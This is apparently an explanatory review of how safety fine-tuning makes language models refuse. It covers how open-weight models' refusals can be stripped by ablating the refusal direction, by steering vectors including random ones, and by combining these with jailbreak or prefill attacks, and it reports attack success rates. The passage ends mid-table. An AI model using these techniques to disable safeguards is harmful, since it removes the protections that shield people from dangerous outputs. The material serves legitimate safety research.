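# Safety fine-tuning under combined activation edits and adversarial prompts

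## What safety fine-tuning does and who can interfere with it

Safety fine-tuning is a stage of training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web. The model gains its knowledge and most of its abilities during pretraining, but it does not learn to treat harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, differently from harmless ones.

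Some models run only on a company's servers. Others are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters (the numbers set by training, also called weights) and run the models themselves. How well a model's refusals hold up depends a good deal on which kind it is.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Asked to complete a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, gives a two-sentence answer and stops.

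The simplest further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. For safety, they mix in harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier experiments, reports that when these pairs make up only about 5% of the examples, that is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. SFT trains the model purely by imitation, so the training data includes examples of refusals but no comparisons between two answers.

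Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds the comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out in three phases:

1. Developers run supervised fine-tuning, as above.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and people pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts those choices. The usual assumption is that only the difference in scores matters: people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.
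3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of phase 1.

If the people doing the choosing prefer a refusal whenever the request is harmful, refusing such requests earns reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in the same paper, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. For any answer $y$, let $g(y)$ be the logarithm of how many times likelier the model in training is to write $y$ than a frozen copy of the starting model is. DPO then minimises

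$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the frozen copy constrains the new model. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the strongest push on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Developers often use these methods in sequence. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes safety SFT followed by safety DPO. Both stages used adversarial prompts and "borderline" prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (for example, asking how to steal the spotlight from a friend). Without borderline prompts, a model tends to refuse too many harmless requests. Small models were worse at making this distinction, and the 8-billion-parameter version needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter version to reach similar safety.

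*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study in Hausa, gives some idea of what each stage contributes. SFT taught the model to phrase refusals more fluently. Adding DPO taught it when to refuse, cutting refusals of harmless prompts to 11% while the model still refused every harmful one. But the wording got worse, and about 95% of the refusals were rated low quality.

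Some recent models are trained to keep their answers safe rather than to refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward, used for OpenAI's GPT-5, that penalises unsafe content in the answer according to its severity and otherwise favours helpfulness. A model trained this way may give a partial, harmless answer where an older one would refuse.

### Inside the model

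A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. We can picture its processing of the question "How do I bake bread?" as a column above each token, with one floor for each layer of the model. At the bottom of each column is a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers that encodes the token. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, so each of its columns has 32 floors.

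Each floor has two components. Attention brings in information from earlier columns, so the column over "bread" can use information from "bake". A small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the result. Both add their output to the vector, which continues upwards. At the top of the last column, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and starts a new column over it.

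The running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write its path through layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. The values at any point are activations. Weights stay the same from one request to the next, whereas activations depend on the text. And because the components communicate by adding to a shared stream, anything an outsider adds on floor 12 goes on to every floor above.

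### What the training leaves in place

Fine-tuning apparently changes the weights only slightly. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with small models whose abilities they knew in advance, such as counting how often a particular symbol occurs in a string. They fine-tuned the models to count a different symbol. Judging by their outputs, the models seemed to have lost the old ability, but pruning a few weights or neurons restored it, as did a few steps of retraining on the original task. The researchers called the thin change that had hidden the ability a "wrapper".

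In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) looked for the same thing in refusal training. They compared SFT, DPO and unlearning (training that also makes harmful answers less likely). All three made only small changes to MLP weights, which mainly affected unsafe requests, moving their activations into a separate cluster. Successful jailbreaks produced activations that resembled those of safe requests, so the changes barely affected them. A limitation is that most of this evidence comes from an artificial grammar rather than real language, although parallel checks on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B gave similar results.

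Evidence from ordinary models also suggests that safety training does not erase harmful knowledge. The literature review in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports that one team undid safety training by pruning 3% of a model's parameters, and that another found that aligned models differ from their originals mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) start from the problem that customers can accidentally remove a model's safety behaviour by fine-tuning it on entirely harmless data.

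Lambert argues that light post-training recipes merely draw out what pretraining put in, but that the large reinforcement learning runs behind current reasoning models do more. That is probably right about reasoning, but evidence that training can add abilities gives no reason to think that refusal training deletes them. Developers who want a model to lack an ability can filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns it, which Barez and colleagues contrast with suppressing the ability later.

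### Three levers and who holds them

If a model still has a harmful ability after safety fine-tuning, a person could try to reach it through three relevant kinds of intervention.

An activation edit changes the residual stream while the model runs. It either adds a fixed steering vector or removes the stream's component along the refusal direction, a single direction used as a proxy for the model's refusal mechanism. Rewriting the weights can make this removal permanent.

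A jailbreak prompt is an input that someone writes, or finds by automated search, to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. It works through text alone, for example by placing the request in a fictional scenario.

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, usually agreeing to the request, and the model continues from there. Refusals tend to appear in the first few tokens, so the reply is already past the point where the model would normally refuse.

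Not everyone can pull all three.

| Who | Jailbreak prompt | Prefilled answer | Activation edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model | Yes | Only if the provider's interface accepts one | No |
| Developer hosting the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, and can leave it on for every user |
| Person running downloaded weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, and can also rewrite the weights |

The middle row is easy to overlook. A developer with no wish to attack its own product may well steer it, because adding a vector takes little effort and changes behaviour without retraining. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The developer adds a steering vector for a benign reason, either to reduce needless refusals or to make the model answer in JSON, a structured data format. Outsiders who cannot see or alter the vector then attack the steered model with prompts alone, so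 the two interventions combine without anyone having planned it.

Combining attacks is the obvious next thing to try for someone who has downloaded a model's weights. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that such a person can mix, adapt and search over attacks in ways that a hosted model does not permit. The attacks they test need no further training of the model, so trying a second one takes little extra work. Whoever runs the model can also leave out external protections such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that screens prompts and answers and that cut violations by 65% on average across Meta's benchmarks.

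Stacking attacks is a practical concern even with prompts alone. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's testers found that several prompt techniques worked across successive versions of the model, particularly when used together.

### Measuring success

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get an answer labeled harmful by a judge, usually another language model. Xiong and colleagues and Kuo and colleagues both use a 13-billion-parameter classifier from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, so any systematic error in the classifier will affect both sets of results. Some studies give the attacker N attempts at each request and count the attack as successful if any attempt works. This best-of-N scoring always gives an ASR at least as high as scoring any one of those attempts alone.

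A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, so researchers also report the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) notes that safety fine-tuning blocks over 95% of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks but also introduces false refusals.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, show both measures moving at once. They trained the same base models by different methods, including SFT and ORPO, a relative of DPO that also learns from pairs of answers. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, were:

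| Training | ASR, adversarial prompts (WildJailbreak) | ASR, StrongREJECT | False refusals (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |

StrongREJECT here mixes plain harmful requests with several simple disguises. XSTest consists of harmless requests that look suspicious, so its figures overstate how often a model would refuse in everyday use. Of the three trained versions, ORPO scores best in every column, though it still refuses far more harmless requests than the base model does. It was also trained on a different mix of prompts, which may explain some of its lead.

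Numbers like these are reasonably trustworthy within a single study but less so across studies, where a gap of two or three points means very little. Nguyen and colleagues use one judge to identify harmful answers and a list of stock phrases to identify refusals, while other teams use other methods. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and the judge. Fraser and colleagues also saw surprising swings in safety scores after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

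### The claim under test

The claim is that safety training resists single interventions but fails under combined ones. The first half already looks doubtful, because after SFT the Llama model above still gave harmful answers to nearly half of the adversarial prompts, with no activation edit or prefill. For the second half, a high success rate for two interventions together is not evidence that combining them matters if one alone already works on almost every request. A fair test has to try each intervention alone, on the same model and the same requests, before combining them.

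## Removing the refusal direction

A fair test of the claim starts with single interventions, and refusal ablation is a convenient first one. It requires no skill at writing prompts and no further training, and researchers have tried it on dozens of open-weight models.

### The calculation

Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the residual stream at the same point for every request. They average each set and subtract one average from the other:

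$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The vector $d$ is called the difference-in-means vector. Anything the two sets share, such as the English language or the form of an instruction, roughly cancels out. This leaves mainly harmfulness and the refusal that goes with it, plus any accidental differences between the sets. Dividing $d$ by its length gives a unit vector $r$, the refusal direction.

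Ablation then subtracts from an activation $h$ whatever part of it lies along $r$:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$$

The dot product $r \cdot h$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, which gives the distance that $h$ extends along $r$.

Consider an imaginary model whose residual stream has only two numbers. Harmful requests average (4, 6) and harmless ones (1, 2), so $d$ is (3, 4). Its length is 5, which makes $r$ equal to (0.6, 0.8). Here are three requests to that model:

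| Request | $h$ | $r \cdot h$ | $h'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to pick a stranger's lock | (5, 5) | 7 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| How to pick my own lock | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| How to bake bread | (6, −2) | 2 | (4.8, −3.6) |

The two lock-picking requests differ only along $r$, so the edit makes them identical and later layers have no basis for treating them differently. The bread request stays distinct because it differs from the other two in the perpendicular direction, which the edit does not change. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so removing one leaves nearly all other information about the request in place.

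Conversely, adding $d$ to the activation for "my own lock" gives (5, 5), the activation for the stranger's lock, so a model that refuses the request about the stranger's lock should now refuse the one about "my own lock".

The harmless activations in the table also moved, because the formula removes the entire component along $r$, not just the excess over the harmless average. This does little damage in most models but causes problems in some.

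Every layer writes to the residual stream, so a later layer could put the direction back. Researchers therefore usually repeat the subtraction throughout the network. They can get the same effect by changing the weights once so that no component writes along $r$. The result is an ordinary model file that anyone can copy and run.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tried both operations on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

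To test the effect of removing the refusal direction, the researchers used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The unedited models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals, and many of the answers were unsafe. The researchers checked each answer for stock refusal phrases and also scored it with a safety classifier, because an answer without those phrases may still contain nothing harmful.

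In a test with 100 harmless instructions, adding the refusal direction caused the models to start refusing those too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

The edit had little effect on most benchmark scores. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 79.9 before the edit. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Its scores fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. The computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model was under $5.

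A second experiment, on 159 HarmBench requests, gives a less uniform picture. The researchers ran it with and without each model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's text. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Unedited | Ablated, with system prompt | Ablated, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
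| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The edit had almost no effect on Llama-2 70B's refusals when its system prompt was in place. Llama 2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's does not, but further checks suggested that the wording alone does not explain the difference between the models. A system prompt protects a model only when someone else hosts it, because anyone running downloaded weights can leave the prompt out. The last column is therefore the relevant one for open-weight models.

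Arditi and colleagues also studied one jailbreak, an adversarial suffix of apparent gibberish that makes Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests. When they appended it to 128 harmful requests, the activations' component along the refusal direction dropped to about the level of harmless requests. A random string of the same length had no such effect. With the adversarial suffix, certain attention heads shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix.

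This result comes from one suffix on one small model. But if other jailbreak prompts work the same way, their effects partly overlap with those of refusal ablation, and combining the two would gain less than one might expect.

### Why one direction can do so much

Refusal depends heavily on one direction, even though it covers requests for everything from malware to hate speech. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces this to the training data. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so each training example pushes the activations in much the same way. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the changes produced by the first tokens of refusals lined up with the refusal direction that researchers find by averaging. More varied openings can spread the changes over more dimensions and make removing a single direction less effective.

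That evidence comes from one small model and explains at most part of the weakness. If it holds more widely, the weakness comes partly from how developers write refusals, which they could change (the section "Training models to withstand activation edits" covers such defences).

### More than one direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues dispute the 2024 title's claim of "a single direction". They searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

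Many directions met both conditions. They form cones, in which any non-negative combination of a few perpendicular vectors also controls refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Control over refusal became less reliable as dimensions were added, though larger Qwen models supported more dimensions.

Several perpendicular refusal directions do not necessarily indicate several mechanisms. Removing one vector initially leaves anything perpendicular to it unchanged, as with the bread request above, but the next layer computes its output from the altered stream, so the edit can affect perpendicular directions later on. Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions and found that the other weakened in later layers.

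The researchers therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met this standard. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each additional independent direction they removed.

It took four of them, however, to beat the single difference-in-means direction, and using more than four helped only slightly. The averaged direction is therefore very effective for controlling refusal, even though it poorly describes how refusal works inside the model.

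*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) measures the effect of removing more than one direction. On Qwen2.5 7B, removing the difference-in-means direction raised attack success from 1% to 65%. Removing five directions found by the paper's method raised it to 96%, compared with 72% and 74% for five directions found by two other methods. On Qwen3 1.7B, the rate rose from 20% to 80% with one direction removed and to 94% with five.

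The same experiments included a control that removed random directions. Removing even ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, though, attack success rose from 22% to 45%, so in very small models, some of the effect of removing the refusal direction may come from general damage to the model.

Removing five directions still counts as a single intervention under the claim, because it is one edit of one kind and the user enters the harmful request unchanged.

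### Recognising harm and refusing it

Arditi and colleagues called their vector the refusal direction because of its effect, and left open whether it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

Chat software inserts fixed formatting tokens between the last word of a request and the start of the answer. The researchers compared the model's activations at that last word with its activations at the last of these tokens. The useful cases were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last word, the activations for these cases clustered by whether the request was harmful, but by the last formatting token they clustered by whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

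This gives two difference vectors, one from each position. In Llama 2 the cosine between them is only about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Adding either vector to the model's activations on a harmless request makes it refuse, so refusals alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

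One reader objected that "No" is a poor sign of refusal here, since a model that was really refusing would decline to answer the question. Zhao and colleagues largely accepted this, and replied that the refusal direction seems to work at a shallow level, by leading the model to produce words that express refusal.

The opposite case supports that reading. When asked whether a request to make a bomb could cause harm, the model answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". It is more likely that the edit produced a negative word regardless of the question than that it made the model judge bomb-making harmless.

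Ablation, then, probably breaks the link between recognising a harmful request and declining it, while leaving the recognition intact. This fits the earlier evidence that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in place and adds a thin layer of behaviour on top. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

The effect of jailbreak prompts is less clear. In the same experiments, all of them lowered the refusal signal overall, but some left the harmfulness signal high. *HARC* (2026) also reports that the two signals are separable, but describes jailbreaks as suppressing both before the answer begins. The results may differ because the teams tested different jailbreaks.

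### Eleven directions and one dial

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request is unclear or asks for something they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest.

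The differences between these directions almost vanished when the researchers added them to the residual stream. Refusals of harmful requests and false refusals of harmless ones rose together, along nearly the same curve for every direction. The style of the refusals still varied. For a question about how to steal money from an old lady, one direction produced the objection that the model had no body, and another produced a claim that it did not understand the question.

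Part of this similarity is a ceiling effect. At the strengths used for the paper's main results, most of the steered models refused nearly everything, which makes any two directions look alike. The researchers also tested weaker settings and report the same pattern, although directions for unclear or impossible requests took effect a little more gradually.

Ablating the direction for one kind of refusal, however, often changed little. In Gemma 2 9B, none of the 11 single-category directions flipped more than about 14% of the refusals in a shared test pool, while a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds flipped 81%. The mixed direction flipped 70% in Llama 3 8B and 87% in Qwen 7B, although a few single-category directions also did well in Qwen, the best flipping 74%.

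Addition is the easier of the two tests to pass. If a model has several routes to a refusal, addition only has to trigger one of them, whereas removal has to block them all. The success of the mixed direction suggests that the routes overlap a good deal. Joad and colleagues found more direct signs of this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into more interpretable features. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to a style or subject.

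### Where the edit misfires

The standard edit does not work on every model. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, tested it on eight models. They applied it only at the last layer, where they could calculate its effect on the next token exactly. Llama-3.2-3B still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and Gemma-2-9B repeated the same few words on half of its prompts.

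Their explanation relies on the fact that ablation measures from zero. At the last layer, the activations for all kinds of text share one large component. If the refusal direction overlaps with this component, the edit changes the activations for ordinary text as well as harmful requests, and has less effect on the part that separates the two. These results come from the last layer alone, so they give little indication of how often ablation throughout the network would fail.

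The two judges in the study, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, scored collapsed text in opposite directions, which could create an apparent effect of 46 points where none exists. A high attack success rate after an activation edit is therefore more reliable if the researchers have checked that the answers are readable.

### Whether newer models resist better

Most of the models so far date from 2023 to 2025. Developers have since had time to respond, and some people who make these edits say that recent models are harder to strip of refusals. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this in November 2026. (Abliteration is the popular name for ablation written permanently into the weights.)

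The study used several methods to edit five pairs of models, each pair an older and a newer release from the same developer. Most methods were variants of removing one or a few directions, and one was a broader edit that does not assume any particular direction. Every method got the same nominal amount of automated search and the same limit on how far it could shift the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. A classifier then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each edited model still refused. These prompts came from test sets separate from the dataset used to make the edits, although 44 matched or closely resembled prompts in that dataset.

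The table gives the percentage refused by the older model, then by the newer one. The last column is the average change from older to newer across the direction-based methods, in percentage points.

| Pair | Unedited | Plain difference-in-means removal | Lowest after any edit | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8, 89.9 | 47.4, 74.3 | 3.9, 14.0 | +10.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3, 89.3 | 73.8, 90.1 | 26.6, 0.6 | +4.7 |
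| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2, 84.1 | 33.5, 68.3 | 3.6, 10.8 | +36.9 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7, 73.6 | 32.8, 28.5 | 3.7, 4.0 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1, 88.5 | 20.6, 54.6 | 4.7, 18.0 | +17.3 |

The changes range from −1 to +37 points, so there is no uniform trend. They are also noisy. When Young repeated the search on the smallest pair with a different random seed, the remaining refusals changed by a median of 9 points and in one case by 25. Only the OLMo increase clearly exceeds noise of that size under both of the study's estimation methods.

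Some of the other increases have explanations unrelated to resistance. The newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen already refused 13 points more than its predecessor before editing, which accounts for its whole increase. The Gemma increase came entirely from malicious-code prompts that the author compiled. On the public benchmarks, the newer Gemma lost more of its refusals than the older one.

A model's architecture, independent of its safety training, can also make the refusal direction harder to remove. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which partly restores a removed direction. Correcting one of the removal methods for this rescaling reduced the remaining refusals in all four models. The reduction was 20 points in Gemma-4-31B, but the correction also badly damaged that model's other abilities.

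For the remaining models, the larger OLMo ones, Young suggests that more varied refusal openings might be responsible. This mechanism was proposed for the small OLMo 2 model, but nobody has measured it in the larger ones.

In the column for plain removal, the simplest version of the edit, models still refused between 21% and 90% of the harmful prompts, and the edit had no useful effect on Gemma-4-31B. A single subtraction therefore isn't enough to stop every model from refusing harmful prompts, although the 2024 results could give that impression.

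For a person trying to break a particular model, though, the column of lowest figures matters more, because they can try several methods. In nine of the ten models, at least one edit brought refusals down to 18% or less. These figures slightly overstate how well the edits work, since they pick the best of several noisy runs. But people outside the study have published edited versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B that refuse only 1.4% and 0.7% of the same prompts, with average scores on ability tests within a point of the originals. Young therefore measured the refusal left after a limited effort, and a more determined person could reduce it further.

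An answer that is not a refusal may still be useless. The HarmBench classifier rated about 75% of the non-refusals from the eight larger edited models as harmful.

Model size does not seem to determine how well refusals withstand removal. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) covers 24 open models with between 0.6 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and finds that the type of safety training and the architecture most reliably predict how easily refusals can be removed. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) found that editing parts of a 320-billion-parameter model separately removed little refusal, while editing them together removed most of it.

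### One intervention is often enough

For many open-weight models, refusal ablation alone gets harmful answers to most requests, so the first half of the claim, that safety training resists single interventions, is false for those models. Safety training may still resist one version of the edit in a particular model, as it did with plain removal in Gemma-4-31B, but a different edit reduced that model's refusals to below 1%.

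If ablating the refusal direction already stops a model from refusing almost every request, a second intervention can add little. The effect of adding a jailbreak prompt or a prefilled answer can therefore be measured only in models that still refuse many requests after ablation.

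## Adding a steering vector

A person who controls a model's activations can also add something to the residual stream instead of removing something. Activation addition, or steering, adds the same vector whatever the request is:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ sets its strength. Many steering vectors target something unrelated to refusal, such as tone or output format, but some still weaken refusal.

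### How steering differs from ablation

Researchers usually build $v$ from contrastive pairs. Each pair consists of two texts that differ in the behaviour of interest, for example one in which a model refuses a request and one in which it complies. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, give the standard formula, which averages the differences over $N$ pairs:

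$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big]$$

In pair $i$, the text $x_i^+$ shows the behaviour and $x_i^-$ does not. The calculation is the same difference-in-means as before, but the examples are matched one to one, so more of the irrelevant content cancels out. Adding $v$ with a positive $\alpha$ should push the model towards the behaviour, and with a negative $\alpha$, away from it.

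Ablation removes each activation's component along a direction, whereas steering shifts every activation by the same amount. In the imaginary two-number model from the previous section, the harmful and harmless averages are 5 apart along the refusal direction $r$. The table compares ablating $r$ with subtracting $5r$ (steering with $v = r$ and $\alpha = -5$). The numbers are positions along $r$.

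| Request | Unedited | After ablation | After subtracting $5r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to pick a stranger's lock | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| How to pick my own lock | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| How to bake bread | 2 | 0 | −3 |

Steering moves the request about the stranger's lock to where the request about "my own lock" used to be, so the model should now answer it. The two requests are still 5 apart, whereas ablation makes them identical. A smaller shift might have left the request about the stranger's lock among those the model refuses. A much larger one would push every request, harmful or not, outside the range of activations seen in training.

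Ablating a random direction also changes an activation much less than adding a random vector can. Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically accounts for only about 1/64 of an activation's length ($1/\sqrt{4096}$). Ablating it removes almost nothing, which fits the earlier finding that removing ten random directions did not change how often Qwen3 8B refused. An added random vector, however, can be as long as the activation itself.

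### When the shift is too large

Suppose someone subtracts $50r$ instead of $5r$. The activation for the stranger's lock goes from (5, 5) to (−25, −35), and the one for baking bread goes from (6, −2) to (−24, −42). This shrinks the angle between them from 63° to 6°. Language models generally rescale the stream before each component uses it, so direction matters more than length, and the later layers receive almost the same input for both requests. With so little information left about the request, the model produces broken text.

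*Steerable by Design* (2026) measured this decline in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. Doubling the strength of a difference-in-means vector raised the score for the intended concept from 0.50 to 0.82, but lowered a combined score for fluency and following instructions from 1.01 to 0.25. At ten times the doubled strength, the combined score was 0.04. The concept score kept rising because the judge still recognised the concept in incoherent text. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that fluency dropped sharply as this kind of steering got stronger. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), steering more token positions made Gemma 2 2B's text more repetitive and less natural.

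Moderate steering can reduce fluency very little. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) steered a model towards particular values, and average fluency fell from 4.16 to about 4.0.

Broken text takes at least two forms. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that some models repeated the same word, while others became incoherent or slipped into another language. Researchers often check for damage with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. This detects incoherent text but not repetition, because a repeated word is easy to predict.

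Either form can distort an attack success rate. Broken text can count as a successful attack or as a safe answer, as Dang and Ngo's study showed with its two judges. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) instructed their judge to treat it as safe. In their tests on Falcon3 7B, harmful compliance rose with steering strength and then fell again as the model's answers became useless, so the fall did not mean the model had become safer.

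### Random and benign vectors

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether steering could weaken refusal by accident. They added random vectors to the activations of open models from several families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench without any jailbreak prompt. An early version reported that harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The version listed for ICLR 2026 gives a range of 1% to 13%.

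The 27% in the early version was Llama 3 8B's compliance rate on only one category of requests, malware and hacking. The later experiments also used weaker steering. Across all requests, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 10% in the early version and 3.8% in the latest one, in which Llama 3.1 8B complied with 4.6%.

These low rates are averages over 1,000 random vectors, and some vectors produced harmful answers considerably more often than others. In Llama 3.1 8B, 387 of the 1,000 vectors produced harmful answers to at least five of the 100 requests.

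The researchers then steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 sparse autoencoder features that stand for recognisable concepts. These features raised compliance by 1 to 4 points more than random vectors did, and 817 of them produced harmful answers. The most effective feature made the model comply with 35 of the 100 requests. The researchers also tried one of the effective features, "brand identity", through a public steering service with the default settings. The model's response to a request for a scam email began with a disclaimer that it would not really write one, followed by the email.

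A feature that worked on one request seldom worked on others, even in the same category of harm. A developer therefore can't clear a steering vector by trying it on a handful of harmful requests. (The section "Why some steering vectors weaken refusal" takes up overlap with the refusal direction, the explanation that *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) favours.)

Korznikov and colleagues made more general vectors by averaging a small set of random ones that had each made the model comply with the same request. They then tested the averaged vector on the other 99 requests. It raised compliance from 5.7% to 63.4% in Falcon3 7B. In Llama 3.1 70B, compliance reached 50.4%, about double the rate for single random vectors. The method worked less well on Qwen2.5 32B. The researchers had also tuned the vectors' strength, so these are the rates for a deliberate attack.

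The judge seems reliable when it labels an answer harmful, since people who checked 100 such answers disagreed with only six. That check doesn't measure how many harmful answers the judge missed, so the rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Noise at every layer

In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also added random noise, but at each layer in turn. They used 100 plain harmful requests from AdvBench, another public collection. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for four of their 12 models.

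| Model | Unedited | Most vulnerable single layer | At least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 6 | 23 | 52 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 11 | 43 | 80 |
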